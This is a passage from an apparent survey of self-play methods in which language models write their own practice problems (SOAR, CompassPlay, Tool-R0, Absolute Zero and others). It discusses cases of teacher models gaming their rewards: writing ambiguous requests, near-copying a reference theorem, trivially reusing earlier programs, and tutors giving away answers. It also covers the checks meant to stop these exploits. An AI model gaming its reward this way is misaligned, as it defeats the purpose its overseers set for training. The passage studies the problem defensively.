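| 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

A teacher that looks for questions on which the student's answers are evenly split is also looking for those on which a vote among those answers is least reliable. The problem is less severe when wrong answers are spread over many values, as they often are in mathematics, because the right answer can then be the most common one with less than half the votes.

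It is worse when many attempts share the same mistake. If half the attempts give the same wrong answer, 40% give the right one and the rest are scattered, the wrong answer will usually win the vote. The teacher then gets close to full reward, and the student trains to repeat the mistake. The wrong labels described earlier came from a fixed set of problems, but here the student's own answers produce them.

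R-Zero accepts only problems whose success rate falls within a hand-set range, as *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) notes. This filter requires the student to attempt every candidate problem several times. It removes the questions on which the student's answers agree least, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that the student gives moderately often.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop and adds a small amount of human data. The teacher sees a few human-written problems as examples, and the student trains on medium-difficulty problems from both the human and generated sets. R-Zero is one of the baselines, but the two methods differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show whether better labels account for any difference.

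### Ambiguous requests

Huang and colleagues warn that a teacher rewarded only for medium difficulty often writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that look hard. They give this as the reason for the checks in Skill Self-Play but do not report how often it happens. Their formula, which is the same as R-Zero's, gives no reward for a task that the student never solves. To exploit the formula, a teacher has to write tasks that the student gets right only by luck.

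The teacher can earn full reward by writing an ambiguous request. Suppose it writes "Move 50 euros between my savings account and my current account" and stores a transfer out of savings as the correct answer. The request doesn't specify the direction, so a student that guesses will match the stored answer in half its attempts, which gives the teacher full reward. This is the same problem as the coin flip, except that the teacher can now write any number of such tasks.

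In Skill Self-Play, a task must pass three checks before the teacher can earn its difficulty reward:

- It has the required format.
- It passes the executable checks that belong to the relevant entry in the skill library.
- When the current student attempts it several times, one answer is more common than any other and matches the stored answer.

The third check catches only some ambiguous requests. If the student attempts the bank transfer ten times and guesses each time, the stored answer wins the vote 38% of the time. A six-to-four win still gives the teacher a reward of 0.8. The executable checks would have to catch the rest of the ambiguous requests.

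Huang and colleagues compared the full system with a simpler form of self-play that had no skill library and relied on filtering finished tasks. With Qwen3-4B, the full system scored 66.7 on tool use and the simpler one 64.1. The simpler system lacked both the library's guidance and its checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. Its accepted tasks also didn't look too hard, since the student solved about 70% of them, compared with 57% of those written with the library's guidance. The filters may partly explain this, because they favour tasks on which most attempts succeed.

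The guidance helped more where the model could hardly write a valid task. Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7 on tool use before training, 20.8 after self-play without the library and 63.6 with it. For logic puzzles, self-play without the library produced no valid puzzles, so Huang and colleagues could not use it as a baseline. In both cases, the teacher could not write tasks well enough, which is a different problem from learning to exploit its reward.

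### Requests that pass the checks in Tool-R0

Acikgoz and colleagues report that exploitation occurred in Tool-R0, where smaller models sometimes wrote tasks that passed every automatic check but were poor training material. They call such cases infrequent and say that stronger models produced fewer, but they give no count.

The teacher in Tool-R0 writes a request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. It earns reward if the chosen tool is on the list, if the call fills in every required field, and if the values in the call appear in the request. The bank transfer passes all three checks, because the amount and both account names appear in the request. The ambiguity also earns reward, because the difficulty reward is highest when the student succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time.

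The teacher also earns reward for coherence, which the current student rates from one to five. Acikgoz and colleagues didn't remove the coherence or validity rewards separately, so the effect of those rewards on exploitation is unknown. They did remove the difficulty reward, and the average fell from 47.8 to 43.5, so that reward may be worth keeping even if a teacher can exploit it.

The full method also did better than training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on any of four existing collections of tool requests, the best of which gave an average of 46.1. This small lead is uncertain because Acikgoz and colleagues had not yet run enough repetitions to report how much the results vary.

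### Shortcuts in working programs

Absolute Zero gets its answers by running programs, which rules out wrong labels but doesn't guarantee that the problems are worth solving. For example, a program could scramble its input with a long calculation and return whether the result is odd or even. It would run without errors and give the same output every time, but a student that can't follow the calculation would have to guess.

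Zhao and colleagues found a different shortcut when they tried to make problems harder by having the teacher write a program f that used an earlier program g. Often f just returned the result of g, so that f(g(x)) = g(x) and the new problem was no harder than the old one. They suggest running the program and penalising this case, but they did not test the penalty. Overall, building new programs from old ones made no significant difference.

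Zhao and colleagues also noticed that some programs contained variables that might give away the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks, possibly because the system calculated the teacher's reward after the removal and so scored it on a slightly different problem from the one it had written. Removing comments, which sometimes explained what a program did, also lowered performance. They suggest that the comments worked as hints and made some otherwise impossible problems solvable, in which case an apparent leak can be part of what makes a problem useful for learning.

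### Loss of variety

A teacher can also write sound problems that are nearly all alike. None of the difficulty rewards above prevents this, because they score each problem separately and every copy of a good problem gets a good score.

Acikgoz and colleagues say that their teacher consistently became repetitive unless they told it what kind of task to write. They therefore randomly chose the subject area, type of conversation, number of tools and number of calls for each task. They do not report testing this fix separately. Skill Self-Play plots its questions by meaning and shows that self-play without the skill library covered a few narrow regions, while the full system covered more. More direct evidence for variety is that students that practised only on tasks from the library did worse on one of the two tool-use benchmarks than students that also practised on freely invented tasks.

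Absolute Zero shows the teacher some of its earlier problems and asks for different ones. With a fixed prompt, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, a bigger drop than from leaving the teacher untrained. Zhao and colleagues think the examples help the teacher cover more kinds of problem. But rewarding variety directly made no significant difference, whether the reward was for programs whose text differed from the examples or for inputs and outputs that had rarely occurred before. A program can be worded differently without requiring a new idea, much as reworded solutions can inflate a novelty count.

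Yu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a set contains, to measure the variety of 1,000 questions from each of several models. The most varied model scored 12.0 without examples. A teacher that drew on all 175 instructions in an existing set scored 29.1, while the instructions themselves scored 20.0. The models were only prompted, not trained on the questions. Yu and colleagues also warn that variety may collapse over many rounds and that early biases may grow, but this test does not measure either effect.

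Variety is also a problem in the work on SOAR and CompassPlay, where teachers trained on learnability collapsed and some teachers resorted to copying.

### When the gains stop

Acikgoz and colleagues extended Tool-R0 from three rounds to five. The smaller models usually peaked around the third round and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while a three-billion-parameter model kept improving. In the main experiment, the teacher's total reward had reached about 0.98 by the second round. It could hardly rise further, so it could no longer show whether the student was still improving.

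Levelling off doesn't prove that a teacher has exploited its reward. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that the two roles, which start from the same model, reach the limit of what that model knows. Yu and colleagues point to incorrect labels, and report a self-training experiment in which a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, then improved only slightly or got worse. The model was trained on labels it had made itself, so errors could accumulate even without a teacher writing problems.

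The third round is not a general limit either. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that work with images and text, and reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 56.6%. Acikgoz and colleagues propose using a stronger model to supply missing knowledge when progress stops, but they have not tested this.

### Where the repairs get their information

The main fixes add information that the difficulty score doesn't contain. Absolute Zero gets it from running programs, SCOPE from a Wikipedia article, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* from problems written by people. SCOPE's judge is no more capable than the student was at the start, but it is useful because it has access to the article and the student doesn't.

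A check's source also helps explain its weak points. Tool-R0's coherence rating comes from the student, so a request that confuses the student may also get past the rating. The diversity rewards in Absolute Zero compare new programs with the model's own earlier output, which contains no information about which differences matter. SCOPE's relevance gate compares the task with an article that the teacher did not write and cannot change. Kwan and colleagues removed this gate only together with the other one, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the protection came from the article.

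Outside information helps only with the property it is used to check. Running a program in Python can confirm its output, and comparing a task with an article can confirm that the task is about the article's subject. Neither check uses information about the target task, so a teacher can pass both with problems that are correct, varied and moderately difficult but teach the student nothing it will need for that task.

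## Does rewarding measured progress on the target work better?

A grounded reward is a teacher reward computed from the student's measured improvement on the target, shown in the right-hand column of the five-task example. Graves and colleagues tried a noisy version of this in 2017. Two 2026 methods, SOAR and CompassPlay, apply the idea to language models that write their own problems. SOAR trains copies of the student and measures their improvement, while CompassPlay estimates the improvement from gradients.

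### A reward for the student's gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, began with mathematics problems from MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench that a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They kept half of these problems from each collection for the final test. MATH supplied 359 training problems and 360 test problems.

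The teacher and the student start as copies of the same model. The teacher's prompt names topics such as algebra and geometry, but the teacher never sees the hard problems. Each round of SOAR works as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, which the algorithm divides into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten steps, which makes 16 short training runs.
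3. Each copy attempts 64 hard problems from the training half.
4. Every question in a set X earns the teacher the same reward,

R(X) = Acc(student trained on X) − Acc(student before training),

where Acc is the share of the 64 hard problems solved, averaged over the four copies.

5. The teacher updates on these rewards, and the student returns to its earlier state.

The last step has one exception: when the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion and collect the questions that led to it. The teacher then has to find questions that help a better student.

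The reward is a weak signal. One more correct answer out of 64 raises it by about 0.016, and the threshold for promotion is less than one extra correct answer per copy. A useless question also gets the same reward as the useful ones in its set.

Nested training of this kind is older than language models. MAML (2017) trains a network so that it can learn a new task in a few further training steps. Dataset distillation searches for a small set of examples that trains a network well. Such methods often calculate how each choice affects every step of the inner training run, which takes too much computation for long runs. SOAR avoids this by using only the final change in accuracy.

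### Results on the problems the model had failed

Sundaram and colleagues tested the promoted questions by training new students on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives pass@32, the share of test problems that a student solves at least once in 32 attempts. Where OlympiadBench has two figures, the first is for teachers rewarded on MATH and the second is for teachers rewarded on HARP.

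| Training questions | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems and questions from difficulty-trained teachers | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Hard problems and questions from SOAR's final teachers | 19.1% | 11.2% | 9.0% / 11.1% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's promoted questions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6% / 12.0% |
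| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

Sundaram and colleagues explain that the starting model scores above zero because 128 failures don't prove that a problem is impossible for it. If a model solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row and about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 32.

On MATH, the promoted questions raised the score 9.3 points above direct training. With a single attempt per problem, accuracy rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, so the problems remained very hard for the student. Ordinary human-written MATH problems worked better on two of the three collections. SOAR is therefore most useful when suitable easier problems don't already exist.

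The difficulty-trained teachers went through the same procedure, but their reward for each set of questions was Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, averaged over the set. Students who practised on 128 of these teachers' questions reached 14.1% on MATH, compared with 19.1% for students who practised on 128 questions from SOAR's teachers.

Part of that gap comes from one of the three difficulty-trained teachers, whose questions led to little or no progress on any of the three collections. The students of SOAR's eight teachers, four for MATH and four for HARP, had much more consistent results. But eleven teachers are too few to show how often each reward fails. If exactly one of them would have failed whatever its reward, there was a 27% chance that it would be one of the three difficulty-trained teachers. Some difficulty-trained teachers also wrote highly effective questions.

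On OlympiadBench, where no teacher earned reward, SOAR's HARP teachers did better than the difficulty-trained ones, but its MATH teachers did not. The advantage of rewarding progress was most consistent on the target where that progress was measured.

### Varied questions, often with wrong answers

As the difficulty-trained teachers' reward rose, their questions became more alike. Their final Vendi score, a measure of variety, was 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model. SOAR's teachers scored 32.0 after training on MATH and 34.7 after training on HARP. The score for the promoted questions is 31.75 in the paper's text and 28.33 in its table, both far above 10.8.

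This difference may be partly due to how each reward scores a set of questions. The difficulty reward averages the questions' separate scores, so 64 copies of one good question earn as much as 64 different questions of the same difficulty. SOAR's reward measures the effect of training on the whole set, and 64 copies would probably teach the student less.

Sundaram and colleagues used another language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to check the questions. It judged about 65% of the promoted questions to be well-posed, but only 32.8% to have fully correct answers. The difficulty-trained teachers' answers were correct 55.5% of the time, yet their students learned less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a model that is stuck. But the question sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness.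 Training students on the same questions with corrected answers would test that effect more directly.

The untrained model could already write useful questions. On MATH, students trained on its questions sometimes did as well as students trained on questions from SOAR's teachers, though with more varied results. Training the teacher seems to have made useful questions more common without giving it a wholly new ability. It also didn't make the teacher better at solving the hard problems.

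### What SOAR costs

Each SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with three billion parameters. Sundaram and colleagues name this compute requirement as the main limitation.

One test gave direct training four times as many attempts per problem to see whether more computation would let it catch up. Pass@32 on MATH rose to 12.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs. An ordinary final training run takes about 12 hours on eight GPUs, so four times that is still less than 400 GPU-hours. This much extra computation was not enough for direct training to catch up, but the test doesn't compare the two approaches using equal computation.

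SOAR was also sensitive to how the teacher wrote its questions. When the teacher wrote the question first and the answer in a second turn, its reward soon levelled off, and students reached only 8.0% to 11.4% on MATH, about the same as with direct training. The result for promoted questions comes from only two teachers per collection, whose students had earned several promotions. The MATH result for SOAR's final teachers is almost identical and covers all four teachers, so selecting successful runs doesn't seem to explain the gain.

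### Estimating the gain from gradients

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the trial training runs with a calculation. Let θ be the student's weights and L_ref(θ) its average loss on reference problems with known solutions. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a verified solution to a new task. One small step of size η on that task changes the weights to θ − ηg. Over such a short distance the reference loss is almost a straight line, so

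L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩,

where g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss. The step therefore lowers the reference loss by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩. This is the kind of inner product that Tzannetos and colleagues avoided computing for every task. CompassPlay computes it only for eligible tasks the teacher has just written.

The inner product also grows with the length of g. Suppose g_ref is (1, 0), one task has the gradient (1, 0), and another has (3, 4). The inner products are 1 and 3, so the second task ranks first although most of its effect has nothing to do with the reference. CompassPlay instead rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients,

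⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖),

which is 1 for the first task and 0.6 for the second. The cosine ignores the size of the gain, so a task that would barely change the student can score as well as one that would change it a lot. In single runs, the cosine still gave better final results than the inner product, by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics, although the inner product led on mathematics for much of the training.

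Difficulty still acts as a filter, because a task earns an alignment reward only if the student solves it in some but not all attempts. The alignment reward is also calculated as if the student imitated a written solution, whereas the real student learns from reward. A version that instead used gradients of the reinforcement learning objective for both the task and the reference took 161 GPU-hours rather than 93, and its accuracy was lower for the same amount of compute.

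*GradAlign* (2026) uses a similar comparison with a small validation set to choose among existing problems. *INFUSER* (2026) also uses estimates of influence, but to guide a model's self-training.

### Coding practice with a mathematics reference

The main test of *CompassPlay* started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and changed only the teacher's reward in Absolute Zero's loop of programming tasks. The reference gradient came from 32 MATH problems that never appeared in the teacher's prompt. The table gives average accuracy on three coding benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks late in training.

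| Teacher | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before self-play | – | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| No reward for the teacher | 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty reward | 3 | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The alignment reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. On mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than leaving the teacher untrained, although the untrained teacher was run only once. The untrained teacher also shared its network with the student, so its questions could still change as the student learned.

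The paper calls the mathematics benchmarks out-of-domain because the student practised only on programs. But the reference problems were mathematical, so the reward steered the student towards mathematics. If the runs are independent, their spread implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for the mathematics gain and 0.4 for the coding gain, so the mathematics gain is less certain.

The lead over the untrained teacher on mathematics is 2.3 points, and about 1.9 of these come from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. On MATH500, which comes from the same collection as the reference problems, the run with an untrained teacher scored 66.1% and alignment scored 63.3%. These results are weak support for the idea that the reward worked by pointing the student towards the reference problems.

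Computing gradients also raised the average time per step from 163 to 222 seconds. At an equal budget of 69 GPU-hours, the gradient-based reward led the difficulty reward by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. At 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both.

### Copies of the reference theorem

The second test in *CompassPlay* used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The student tried to prove 3,323 target theorems. For each new task, the teacher saw a theorem the student had already proved, and the gradient of that proof served as the reference.

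The easiest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem in the prompt, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies of it. In an earlier check, 77.5% differed only in names and spacing. With the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by iteration 40, presumably because a theorem the student has already proved tends to be easy.

The researchers fixed this by multiplying the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols and words the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. A copy with a cosine of 0.95 and a J of 0.9 then scores 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.40 and a J of 0.3 scores 0.28. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards.

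With this factor, the student took 93 iterations to prove as many targets as the difficulty reward's student had proved in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. The final totals were 2,031 and 2,010, but each method ran only once, so the difference of 21 could easily be chance. Averaged over iterations 15 to 115, the combined reward was 13.6 theorems ahead of the difficulty reward, alignment alone was 3.1 ahead, and novelty alone was 7.9 behind.

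This reference is further from the target than the one in the coding test. It points towards a theorem the student can already prove, while progress means proving the others. The novelty factor stops the teacher from repeating the known theorem, but it doesn't measure whether a new theorem would help the student prove the remaining ones.

SOAR's teacher never sees its targets, so it cannot copy them. Sundaram and colleagues report that in early experiments, the teacher often copied example questions included in its prompt.

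### The rerun of SOAR

Neither SOAR nor CompassPlay seems to have a clear independent replication. *CompassPlay* includes a rerun of SOAR, but it is a poor test of the original. No public code was available, so the researchers rebuilt SOAR in their own system, and they list five differences from the published method. One network played both teacher and student, and the student made one attempt per problem in its trial runs instead of the original 32. They ran it once, for 20 rounds instead of 200.

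The SOAR rerun used 109 GPU-hours, compared with an average of 95 for CompassPlay, and finished at 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, below the untrained starting model on both. These results support the claim that SOAR needs a lot of compute and is hard to transfer to a new setting, but they don't show that it would fail with its original design and training budget.

*GASP* (2026) uses hard target problems in programming, rather than measurements of the student's gain, to guide what the teacher writes. It gives the teacher a hard problem and asks for an easier variant, then for a harder variant of that one. It reports a 2.5% improvement over unguided self-play when the model has 20 attempts per problem, and its students solved some hard problems that no baseline solved.

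*Asking the Right Questions* (2026) scores each helper question by how well a model then does on a competition problem. Some questions misled the model, while the best raised its score substantially. Because a question can score well by chance, the researchers picked the best ones using ten solutions and reported the score on ten others. They suggest using this score as a training reward.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the teacher's reward alone. In its experiments, removing the filter on generated tasks led to irreversible collapse regardless of the reward. When the student was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, giving the teacher access to verified answers made the collapse faster. The verified answers gave that teacher better information about correctness, but they did not measure progress on the target.

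The Craftax curriculum of Pappalardo and colleagues comes closest to rewarding measured progress on the target among recent work outside language-model training, although it predicts the benefit for the target instead of measuring it.

### What a test of progress can miss

A measured gain is still a proxy if the test differs from the target. CompassPlay's 32 reference problems cannot represent every skill in mathematics, and a task that teaches a skill they leave out earns credit only if its gradient happens to match the gradients of the reference problems. SOAR draws its 64 test problems from a larger pool and changes them each round, but it still gives no direct credit for skills outside that pool.

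*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) shows how much the choice of test matters when measuring progress. The teacher is a tutor that talks a student through a mathematics problem. The student is a language model whose weights never change, so anything it learns has to be in the conversation. If the student retakes the same problem with the tutor's messages still visible, the tutor can get full reward by giving away the answer.

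They therefore test the student on a new variant of the problem and hide everything the tutor wrote. If the student's success rate rises from p_before to p_after, the gain is

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

so a rise from 0.40 to 0.55 counts as 0.25. Two further checks, or gates, replace this reward with a penalty if the tutor makes a false statement or hands over the solution. The table compares the full method with two reduced versions. The last column gives how often an automatic judge preferred the tutor's message to a human teacher's.

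| Version | Measured gain | Solution given away | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without a new test problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The measured gain hardly changes, although the tutors behave very differently. Hiding the tutor's messages removes the benefit of giving away the solution but adds no penalty for it, so training doesn't push the tutor to stop. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, with a four-billion-parameter tutor. *Sherpa* (2026), another method for training tutors, estimates improvement by testing the student repeatedly with and without the conversation.

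The reward also changed how the tutor taught. After training, it asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, but it stopped assigning independent work. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, and the reward covered only one problem.

Teachers that write practice problems can also miss tasks that help only later. SOAR measures the gain after ten training steps, and CompassPlay estimates it for a single small step. If a task begins to help only after a hundred steps, neither method rewards the teacher for it. SOAR's promotions don't solve this, because they depend on gains the student has already made. Longer trials would find more of these tasks, but extending all 16 runs in each round from ten steps to a hundred would require about ten times as much compute for that part of the training.
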